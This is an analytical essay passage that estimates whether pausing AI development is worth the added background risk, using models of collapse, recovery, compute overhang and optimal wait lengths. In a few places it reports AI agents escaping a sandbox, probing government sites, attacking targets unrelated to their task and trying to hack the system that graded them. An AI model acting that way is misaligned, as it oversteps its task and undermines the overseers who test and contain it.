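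On this view, two disasters with the same death toll can do different amounts of long-term damage. A nuclear war burns buildings and machines that several later civilizations might have reused, while a pandemic leaves them intact. A long gap between civilizations could also help, because forests would regrow and carbon dioxide would slowly leave the atmosphere.

Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapse in more detail. They ran each of ten possible futures for humanity, which differ in their governments and use of resources, 200 times over 1,000 years. A society in the simulation collapses when it runs out of resources or suffers a random catastrophe. It then stays dormant for a set period and restarts with part of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Across all ten, societies were active between 38% and 100% of the time.

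We can reproduce the 38% by hand. That society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It spends 100 years dormant, restarts with 60 units and runs out again 24 years later. This cycle repeats, so the society is active for about 384 of the 1,000 years. Blanco and colleagues describe it as a low-impact society, yet they give it the fastest resource use of the ten. They say they chose the collapse and recovery values to fit each scenario rather than from observation.

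The simulation is useful for comparing ways to make societies more resilient. In most of the collapse-prone futures, using resources more slowly and restoring a larger share of them changed the results more than shortening the dormant period or having fewer random catastrophes did. But the simulation provides no evidence about q, because every simulated society recovers automatically after each collapse.

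### The share of collapses that would be permanent

The table gives the values of q and L that follow from three sets of judgements about survival, the return of industry and the prospects of a recovered civilization.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |
| Industry returns if they do | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery (q) | 97% | 89% | 67% |
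| Share of collapses that are permanent | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| Prospects of a recovered civilization (v) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average loss of future value (L) | 3% | 20% | 47% |

The share of collapses that would be permanent is therefore plausibly about 3% to 33%, and about 10% is a reasonable middle value. The survival estimates are high because Rodriguez thought extinction likely only if a disaster left fewer than about one person in 100,000 alive, and few global collapses would be that deadly. Even the pessimistic estimate of 95% allows for a substantial chance that a shared threat reaches every group. The largest source of doubt is whether industry would return. The estimated chance is 70% if fuel shortages and the uniqueness of the industrial revolution are serious obstacles, and 97% if surviving knowledge and thousands of years of further attempts would usually overcome them.

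The basis for all these numbers is weak. Nobody has observed a global collapse, and people who recovered from regional ones could usually draw on neighbours who had not collapsed. Rodriguez described her work as a first step and reported spending only about an hour on whether the survivors in her worst case could withstand later droughts, storms and epidemics. The optimists are also not independent of each other, because MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project and some of her research went into his book.

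In *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, MichaelA (2020) proposed to systematically estimate the chance of recovery from different kinds of collapse, but took a job on nuclear risk and never did so. A commenter, Michael Wiebe, doubted that the estimates would have helped much, because they would have come almost entirely from the modeller's assumptions. The table's results depend on assumptions in the same way. Someone who believes, like Kemp, that a modern collapse would probably be irreversible could reasonably choose a q below 67%, but would need to explain what would prevent people from rebuilding for tens of thousands of years.

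## Working out what a pause would change

If a pause delays transformative AI, it adds background risk only during the delay, and only from the dangers that AI would have removed. Suppose the delay is ten years, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and AI would have removed half of it. The delay then adds a risk of about 0.5%, far less than the 9.5% background risk over a century. Whether 0.5% is too much depends on how much safer AI becomes during the pause.

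### Kinds of pause and how long they could last

The pauses discussed in the debate that Alexander summarised in 2023 differ mainly in what would end them. The simplest would end after a fixed time, such as the six months that thousands of people had requested in an open letter. No participant defended this kind, partly because companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway. A pause can therefore delay AI development by much less time than the pause itself lasts.

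A "surgical" pause would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and would end before rivals caught up. A leading company could do this alone, but it would have to know how close the danger was and how far behind its rivals were. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had an agency that could test advanced models. It could continue in practice after that if the agency approved few models. Supporters of a total stop want it to last until people know how to build AI safely. Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop working for more than a few years, though he acknowledged that it might gain a few decades.

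Barnett argued that a pause could also become indefinite without anyone planning it. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. One of his precedents was Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out. He expected an AI pause to be extended by default because nobody can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions, and because restarting would look more dangerous as unused computing power accumulated.

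Some moratoria end quickly. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty. These cases are too few and too different from AI to show how likely either outcome would be for an AI pause.

Barnett also thought that an indefinite pause would be very hard to enforce and might require a global police state. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. If an international ban made computer hardware 11 times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten this period. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months. If both trends continued, the ban's effect on the cost of training AI would disappear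 in about two years. A law with no end date could therefore cause only a short delay unless governments also stopped research on hardware and algorithms.

### Proposals and pauses in 2026

The most ambitious proposals in late 2026 are for an international halt. Some governance researchers want countries to build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide) and later use it to halt frontier development.

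Other proposals would prepare for a slowdown without committing to a halt. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China develop guidelines together and prepare ways to verify compliance. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists a temporary pause as the first of four options. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until regulators can limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, the models they use for AI research, or the risks they take.

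Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports legal speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

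In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A government that wanted a long pause would have to go far beyond this accord.

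OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that the company was moving resources towards safety. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident in which AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

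Background risk is irrelevant for pauses this short. Ord's estimates for causes other than AI imply a risk of 0.07% a year, or about 1 in 43,000 over 12 days. The pause added that much risk only if it delayed transformative AI by the full 12 days, and it may not have delayed it at all, because other companies kept working.

The pauses did coincide with some safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposed that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desired results, should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, the company's frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These measures make it harder for a badly behaved model to do damage, but they are not evidence that the company learned in a few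 weeks how to make models behave well.

### Whether AI would become safer during a pause

Pausing AI can make sense even when AI is unlikely to cause disaster, though people often argue as if it couldn't. *AI pause can be the best course of action* gives an example in which a five-year pause reduces AI risk from 5% to 4%. At 0.07% a year, the pause would add only about 0.35% of background risk, so it would improve humanity's long-term prospects.

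Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

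His judgement is informed, but he has not measured the gain. His company is also ahead of its competitors, as Karpf points out, and a coordinated slowdown could help it stay ahead. The bacteria comparison could apply again if the systems that eventually threaten human control differ from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023. Some campaigners against AI risk doubt that a couple of extra years would be enough to solve alignment.

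What companies do with their computing power during a pause could matter as much as its length. In Gan's scenario, half of a lab's usual learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, since staff learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Gan's assumptions give these results for a year's pause:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of learning about safety | Later danger removed |
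|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times the usual speed | 40% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | Usual speed | 64% |
| Safety research also gets the share freed from capability research | 2.2 times the usual speed | 89% |

The first version is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors only have to check that no computing power goes into training or research. In the third, they have to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and much research does both. AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish their safety research, so that any company using it to hide capability research would share the benefits with competitors. Companies might then keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful.

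All three percentages are based on the assumption that knowledge gained from today's models protects equally well against later ones. If that knowledge loses value as AI changes, an early pause achieves less, which strengthens the case for a later one. AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late, when more capable AI can help with the research. But waiting for the best moment is risky because people may not recognise it until it has passed.

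### Rivals and stored-up computing power

If only one country pauses, its rivals can use the time to catch up. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause by the leader alone could therefore gain about a year. If it lasted much longer, it might mainly change who builds transformative AI first, and the participants in the 2023 debate worried that the least careful developers would be the ones to keep going.

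AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy, whether by stealing them or training on their outputs. This would make a pause by one country more useful, but Chinese companies could still do their own research.

A one-year delay may be too short if safety research is unproductive. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, no plan can keep both promises.

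The other common objection is that a pause would create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that lets companies advance suddenly afterwards. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much and does research twice as fast. The equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start of the final stretch delays its end by only about five months.

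Whether this catching up is dangerous depends on how risk changes with speed. Suppose the monthly danger from advancing AI is proportional to v^n, where v is the speed of progress. The time needed to advance by a given amount is proportional to 1/v, so the total danger of that advance is proportional to

v^n × 1/v = v^(n − 1)

If n is 1, moving faster makes each month more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous months, and the two effects cancel. If n is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger of the advance.

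Gan assumes that n is 1. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of losing control from 75% to about 70%, even if researchers learn nothing about safety, because the lab later spends less time operating its most dangerous models. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. But if companies or governments need time to notice and correct mistakes, n is probably greater than 1, and a sudden advance could then cancel the benefit of even an early pause.

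A regulator could prevent the jump by limiting what companies do after the pause. After a one-year pause, a lab in the scenario could match its original pace with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. If it also spent the whole pause on safety research, the chance of losing control would be 8%, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. The overhang is therefore more an objection to lifting a pause all at once than to pausing, though a government has to be able to enforce the later limits as well as the pause itself.

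### Whether AI would remove the other dangers

Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, think people should worry about AI never being developed as well as about AI going wrong. They argue that without advanced AI, humanity would probably stagnate and might never settle other star systems. If most of the future's potential value lies in those settlements, permanent stagnation would be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

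Like MacAskill's worry about stagnation, this is a much stronger argument against giving up AI forever than against delaying it. A civilization that might last for millions of years loses little by starting its expansion 30 years late. Bostrom once calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. A temporary pause would therefore harm the long-term future mainly through the risk that something ruins humanity during the pause.

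Advanced AI might remove some of those dangers. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the same abilities could produce vaccines quickly during a pandemic. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against AI built carelessly or used maliciously. But he says people could also misuse AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a system that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen.

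We can use Sotos's estimate of the yearly risk from pathogens, E × P, to see how these effects combine. Suppose AI triples E, the number of people who could release a catastrophic pathogen, and AI-designed defences then stop half of the attacks. The risk becomes 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 times what it was. The share of the risk that AI removes, g, is then −0.5, so delaying AI would make people safer from pathogens. If the defences stop 90% of the attacks instead, the risk falls to 0.3 times its old level and g is 0.7.

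Even if AI eventually makes the world safer from pathogens, it could first make it more dangerous. Software that gives instructions to an attacker can spread in days, while vaccines need factories and trials, and better ventilation means altering millions of buildings. Developers can shorten the dangerous period by restricting dangerous requests and giving defenders access first, as long as attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere.

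AI's effect on nuclear war is harder to predict. It might help countries verify treaties or detect false alarms, but it might also help one country find another's hidden missiles and so make a first strike more tempting. An aligned superintelligence that everyone trusted could perhaps end rivalries between countries, but AI with effects only as large as the industrial revolution's might leave them in place, as industrialization did.

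### Risks that follow the calendar and risks that follow technology

A delay adds years of exposure to natural dangers such as asteroids, but for man-made dangers, slower progress prolongs some risks and postpones others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the sum, over all levels, of

risk per year at that level × years spent there

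If humanity must pass through a 100-year stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5%. At half the speed, the stage takes 200 years and the total risk is 18%. They argue that even a return to the technology of 1924 would not make humanity safe, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

This model favours speed only if technology eventually becomes safe, so they also ask why it should. In their second model, technology allows a maximum level of consumption A, and society keeps a share x of it after paying for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

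A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0

If society keeps devoting the same share x to consumption as it grows richer, risk rises with technology. If it instead fixes consumption at C and spends all further gains on safety, then x = C/A and the risk is proportional to A^(α − β), which falls as A grows. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the risk in the first case and halves it in the second. A real society would do something in between. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and protecting their lives matters more, so risk can rise at first and later fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that standard economic models also predict that safety will become a higher priority, and that the data seem consistent with this.

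However, the model assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption for the whole society, which rival governments and AI companies racing each other do not do.

The contrary view is that slower science also delays new weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this view is right. Suppose safety improves as time passes, perhaps because institutions mature, so that yearly risk at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2). The first factor represents dangerous technology, which grows faster when k is larger, and the second represents the protection that comes with time. If k is less than 1, total risk over all time is 1/(1 − k), and the chance of survival is e^(−1/(1 − k)). The chance of survival is 37% with no technological growth (k = 0), 14% with k = 0.5, and zero with k at 1 or above.

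The effect of a pause therefore depends on what ends the danger. Suppose that, at today's pace, biologists will make it easy to engineer a catastrophic pathogen in 20 years and will have reliable defences in 40, with a risk of 0.1% a year in between. If a pause on AI halves the pace of biology, the dangerous period runs from year 40 to year 80, and its total risk rises from 2% to 3.9%. But if the pause ends in year 30 with a well-aligned AI that removes the danger immediately, slower biology reduces the risk from 1% to zero, because people avoid the ten dangerous years they would have faced at today's pace.

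Few dangers fit either case perfectly. Nuclear weapons already exist, so slower science can't postpone their arrival, and much of the risk from nuclear war builds up with time. For pathogens, slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up vaccines and detection would be better than changing the pace of all biology. A pause on AI doesn't prevent governments from doing this.

### The danger from AI that already exists

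Alexander's 2023 forecast was about a world in which AI never comes. A pause that started now would leave the AI of 2026 in use. That AI could help scientists and slow some kinds of decline, but it could also raise the background risk.

The clearest recent evidence comes from computer security. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei notes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's model Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI has since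 released Astra.

Several hundred billion dollars is less than 1% of the world's yearly output, so even the disaster Amodei describes would not be a collapse. But attacks on power, water and food supplies could do more harm than you would expect from the financial loss, especially if they came during a war or a pandemic.

The danger from existing AI could easily exceed the rest of the background risk. In Gan's scenario, pausing for a year at the start of the final stretch, while safety research continues at its usual share, carries about a 1.8% chance of humanity losing control to the AI already in operation. That is roughly 25 times the 0.07% annual risk from other causes, based on Ord's estimates. Gan's scenario is pessimistic, but if its total danger were 10% rather than 75%, with everything else in proportion, the year would still add about 0.14%, twice Ord's rate.

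A pause that only stopped new training would leave this danger in place. Regulators could reduce it by making companies withdraw models that behaved badly, or by restricting what agents may do without supervision. But they could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

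## Running the calculation for humanity's long-term future

If we use Alexander's figure of a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, building AI today gives humanity an 80% chance of a good outcome. The best length for a pause is the one that raises this chance the most.

### Three background rates

If we take Alexander's 50% chance of disaster per century literally and treat every disaster as permanent, we get the highest of the three rates, 0.69% a year. If civilization recovers from nine in ten of those disasters, we get the second rate, 0.069% a year. Ord's estimates for causes other than AI come to almost the same figure, so a reader who trusts Ord can use the second rate without relying on Alexander's estimate.

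The third comes from the ranges for collapse, recovery and slow decline. The disaster record and the forecasts put the rate of global collapse between about 0.02% and 0.2% a year, with a geometric mean of about 0.06%. If a collapse destroys 20% of the future's value on average, the expected loss from collapse is 0.06% × 0.2, or 0.012% a year. Slow decline adds about 0.006% a year over the first 50 years. The total is a little under 0.02% a year, or 2% a century.

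Taking the most optimistic value for every input gives less than 0.001% a year. The most pessimistic values give about 0.13% a year, which is 0.2% × 0.47 plus 0.035% for a slow decline whose risk is spread evenly. Alexander's full rate is five times higher than the pessimistic figure.

All three rates apply only if a well-behaved AI would remove the whole background risk. If it would remove only half, each rate should be halved.

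### The best length for a pause

Suppose AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.69%. Humanity should build AI once its risk has fallen to

0.0069 / (0.0069 + 0.10) ≈ 6.5%

Treating both rates as continuous, AI risk after t years is 0.2 × e^(−0.1t), so it reaches 6.5% after

ln(0.20 / 0.065) / 0.10 ≈ 11 years

The chance of lasting 11 years is about 92.5%, and AI built then has a 93.5% chance of going well. The chance of both is 0.925 × 0.935, or about 86%. The same steps give the other lines:

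| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | Build when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of lasting that long | Chance that AI then goes well | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 10% | 6.5% | 11 years | 92.5% | 93.5% | 86% |
| 0.069% | 10% | 0.69% | 34 years | 97.7% | 99.3% | 97% |
| 0.02% | 10% | 0.20% | 46 years | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.69% | 2% | 26% | None | 100% | 80% | 80% |
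| 0.069% | 2% | 3.3% | 89 years | 94.0% | 96.7% | 91% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 1.0% | 150 years | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96% |
| Any of the three | None, or AI risk rises | Already there | None | 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the fourth line, AI risk is already low enough to justify building, so waiting can only do harm. Someone who accepts Alexander's most pessimistic view of the century and expects slow safety progress should therefore oppose even a short pause. If either belief is replaced with the alternative in the table, a pause of at least a decade becomes worthwhile.

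The longest waits are the least reliable, because the third rate includes slow decline at its average yearly risk for the next 50 years, and the danger from depopulation would probably grow after that. If the yearly risk from depopulation instead starts at zero and rises steadily, as in the earlier estimate of 10% over 300 years, the best wait in the sixth line falls from 150 years to about 115.

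Most of the benefit also comes early, so a government that could sustain a pause for only ten years would still get most of what a perfect pause offers. At a background risk of 0.069% and a 10% yearly fall in AI risk, a ten-year pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 92%, and the next 24 years add only five percentage points.

Much faster progress makes the ideal pause shorter. The 64% yearly fall in Gan's scenario comes from an illustrative example by AI Futures Project, in which regulation based on safety cases lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. At that speed, the ideal pauses for the three background rates are about 3, 5.5 and 7 years, and the chance of a good outcome is at least 97% in each case.

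The best length of a pause also depends on how AI risk falls over time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and guesses that each year of alignment research would reduce that by about one percentage point. This decline is linear, so the last point is as easy to remove as the first. If AI risk fell from 20% to zero at one point a year, the best wait would be 20 years at all three background rates, because each year's reduction in AI risk would exceed the added background risk until AI risk reached zero. McAleese acknowledges that the easiest discoveries may come first, in which case a fall by the same proportion each year is the better guess.

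### Break-even rates

To decide whether to start waiting at all, we only need to compare the first year's gain with the first year's danger. Waiting pays if

k × r / (1 − r) > m

where k is the yearly proportional fall in AI risk, r is AI risk now and m is the background risk. With r at 20%, r/(1 − r) is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. So waiting pays only if a quarter of the yearly fall in AI risk exceeds the background risk. At 0.69% a year, AI risk has to fall by more than 2.8% a year.

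| AI risk if built now | Fraction of k that counts | Fall needed at 0.69% background risk | At 0.069% | At 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 13% a year | 1.3% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 6.2% a year | 0.62% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 1/4 | 2.8% a year | 0.28% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.69% a year | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The safer AI already is, the faster safety research has to progress to justify a pause, because there is less danger to remove and more to lose by waiting. Someone who accepts both the surveyed AI researchers' median risk estimates of 5% to 10% and Alexander's full background rate would need to expect safety progress of 6% to 13% a year to support any pause. At the two lower background rates, progress of 2% a year is enough at every level of AI risk in the table.

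McAleese makes the same comparison with slightly different arithmetic. He argues that if a year of research removes one percentage point of AI risk, delay is right unless the year adds more than about 1% of other risk. With AI risk at 50%, the threshold should be 2%. In half of the cases where another disaster destroyed humanity's future during the delay, AI would have destroyed it anyway, so each percentage point of other risk reduces the chance of a long-term future by only half a point.

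The correction doesn't change his conclusion. Using Ord's figures, he puts the total risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers at 0.003% a year. The risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies is about 8% a century, or roughly 0.09% a year. Both rates are far below either threshold. The difference between them matters for very long pauses, since a 1,000-year pause would carry a risk of about 3% at the lower rate and almost 60% at the higher one.

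### Pauses that leave AI no safer

People proposing a pause have to pick a length without knowing how fast AI risk will fall. In July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. That is about 13 years away. The table gives the chance of a good outcome after a 13-year pause, compared with 80% for building now:

| What happens to the 20% AI risk | 0.69% background risk | 0.069% | 0.02% |
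|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% a year | 86.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Falls by 2% a year | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Stays at 20% | 73.1% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Rises to 25% | 68.5% | 74.3% | 74.8% |

At the two lower background rates, a pause that achieves nothing loses less than one percentage point, and one that makes AI more dangerous loses much more. Switching between those two rates changes the result by about half a point, while raising safety progress from 2% to 10% changes it by ten points. Unless Alexander's full rate is nearly right, someone deciding about a pause of this length should put far more effort into predicting its effect on AI than into estimating how fragile civilization is.

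The rise to 25% is invented but plausible. In the debate that Alexander summarised, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, that the least cautious researchers would move their work to countries without a pause, and that safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments. She also expected the decision to end the pause to become a political fight largely unrelated to the state of the research. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

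Forecasts can make the gain from slowing down look larger than it is. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a catastrophe caused by AI was five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress. Part of that gap may be a real gain, since forecasters on both sides agreed that slower progress gives society more time to adapt. But AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant to human workers. People in that world have not yet faced more powerful AI, so some of the danger is only postponed.

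AI systems already in use also pose a risk during a pause. Gan's scenario begins with a 0.235% chance per month of losing control to the existing model. Scaled down to match a total AI risk of 20%, this is about 0.45% a year, more than 20 times the third background rate. In Gan's model, this danger shrinks as safety research succeeds, so if AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is still more than 40 years, but the added danger lowers the chance of a good outcome from 99% to about 95%. If AI risk falls by only 2% a year, even the best wait improves that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to justify a pause.

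### When the background rate is uncertain

Nobody knows which of the three background rates is right, and the best way to combine them depends on the length of the pause.

For a short pause, a good approximation is to use the average of the possible annual rates of collapse, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the most likely rate. Even a small chance that Alexander's 0.69% a year is right should therefore affect the estimate. If you are 90% confident in 0.02% but think there is a 10% chance that Alexander is right, the average is 0.087%, more than four times the rate you consider most likely.

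For a long pause, the average rate overstates the danger. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the equivalent result for interest rates. An economist who is unsure of the future interest rate should calculate the present value of a future dollar under each possible rate and average those values, rather than average the rates. The resulting effective rate falls over time towards the lowest rate that could be correct. The same mathematics applies to survival, because a constant hazard reduces the chance of surviving as a constant interest rate reduces the present value of a future dollar.

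Suppose the background risk is equally likely to be 0.69% or 0.02% a year. The chance of surviving t years is then

0.5 × e^(−0.0069t) + 0.5 × e^(−0.0002t)

As time passes without a disaster, the higher rate becomes less believable, since a world with that rate would more often have ended already.

| Years survived | Chance of surviving that long | Chance that the higher rate is true, given survival | Effective rate per year |
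|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.36% |
| 10 | 97% | 48% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 74% | 34% | 0.25% |
| 300 | 53% | 12% | 0.10% |

Applying the initial average of 0.36% for the whole 300 years would put the chance of survival at 34% instead of 53%. Over ten years, the two methods differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The gap becomes much larger over longer periods. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. If annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be correct, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%.

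Averaging the recommended waits can be worse than not waiting at all. Suppose AI risk falls by 2% a year. If the annual background risk is 0.69%, humanity should build AI now, and if it is 0.02%, humanity should wait 150 years. The average of these is a wait of 75 years, which gives a 94% chance of a good outcome if the background risk is low but only 57% if it is high. The average chance is about 75%, compared with 80% from building at once. The best fixed wait, about 16 years, raises it to only 81%.

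Survival is evidence only about dangers that stay the same. A century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the risk from a weapon invented in its last decade. Observing survival is also a slow way to learn how large the risk is, as the table shows. Near misses or better evidence about pathogens could settle that question sooner.

Uncertainty about safety progress has a similar effect. If AI risk is equally likely to fall by 10% or by 2% a year, the expected risk after 34 years is 5.4%, about twice what a steady 6% fall would leave. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the case where research is slow. But researchers can partly observe their progress, so a pause with regular reviews would let a government end it early if research achieved little. That is safer than fixing the length in advance.

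### Common mistakes

The most tempting error is to compare the 20% risk from AI directly with Alexander's 50%, and arguments that do this usually don't mention how long the pause would last. The 50% is the risk over a whole century without AI. At a constant rate, a ten-year pause carries only a 6.7% risk. Pausing also doesn't remove the 20%, because humanity still has to face whatever AI risk remains when the pause ends. The direct comparison applies to a different choice, between building AI now and giving it up for at least a century.

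Mixing yearly and century figures can produce errors of up to a hundredfold. McAleese thinks a year of research removes 1% of AI risk, while the 8% risk from other new technologies builds up over 100 years. Someone who overlooks this difference might conclude that AI should come as soon as possible. A percentage given without a time period is a sign of this mistake.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that changing the period over which a risk is measured can also make reducing it look easier than it is. To reduce its total risk over the next billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point, humanity would need at least that large a chance of surviving the whole period, which requires a risk per century below about two in a million. Thorstad also separates relative from absolute reductions. In the calculations here, a 10% yearly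 fall is relative, so it takes AI risk from 20% to about 18% in the first year. Misreading it as ten percentage points a year would put the risk at zero after two years.

People who equate the fall of a state with global collapse tend to cite Rome, or the average lifespan of empires, to support a background risk of 0.3% a year or more. If the background risk is 0.34% a year, the rate at which the empires Ciliberti studied ended, and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 18 years. With the third background rate, it is 46 years.

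Counting a global collapse as extinction leads to a similar error if civilization could recover. This happens when someone puts a forecast of "collapse" into the formula without any estimate of recovery. If Alexander's 0.69% were entirely a rate of global collapse, and the average collapse destroyed 20% of the future's value, the background risk would be 0.14% and the best wait would be 27 years instead of 11. It would also be a mistake to count such a collapse as harmless because some people would survive it.

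Double counting is harder to spot because each number can be correct on its own. Ord's 17% chance of existential catastrophe includes 10% from AI. Anyone who uses the whole 17% as background risk and then adds a separate AI risk has counted AI twice, which shortens the calculated best wait from about 34 years to 24. A calculation can also count a pathogen twice, once as a cause of extinction and once as a cause of collapse. Listing the causes included in each figure makes any overlap visible.

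A related mistake is to treat a transition risk, which is faced once, as a state risk, which accumulates over time. If the arrival of superintelligence carries a 10% risk, spreading that risk over a century as 0.1% a year and then continuing at that rate counts the same transition again every century.

Thorstad also identifies a mistake that supporters of a pause are more likely to make, which is to assume that surviving one danger secures the whole future. If other dangers still posed a 20% risk per century after AI arrived, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average. A 34-year wait would then be a noticeable part of that time, and the good that AI could do in those years would no longer be negligible compared with the long-term future.

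## Running the calculation for people now alive

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. A 34-year wait would use up most of that time, even though it would barely affect humanity's long-term prospects. Similarly, taking 500 years to recover from a collapse would barely matter to the long-term future, but nobody who lived through the collapse would see the recovery.

Ordinary deaths don't appear in the long-term calculation, because new generations replace the people who die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, they would be the main drawback of delay. OpenAI's 12-day pause in September 2026 added almost no background risk, but two million people died during it. If the pause had delayed such an AI by the full 12 days, many of those deaths would count against pausing.

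*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a 1985 model by the economist Olivier Blanchard to show that mortality alone can make a person discount the future at a constant rate. Someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year has a 36% chance of living to enjoy a benefit 40 years away. A person who counts only their own life can therefore use the long-term formula, m/(m + k), with their own death rate in place of the background risk. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, a background risk of 0.069% means waiting until AI risk falls to 0.69%, while a death rate of 2.5% means waiting only until it falls to 20%. This is why Binder warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

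### Risky surgery and the 97% figure

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of this perspective. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. The patient might reasonably wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe.

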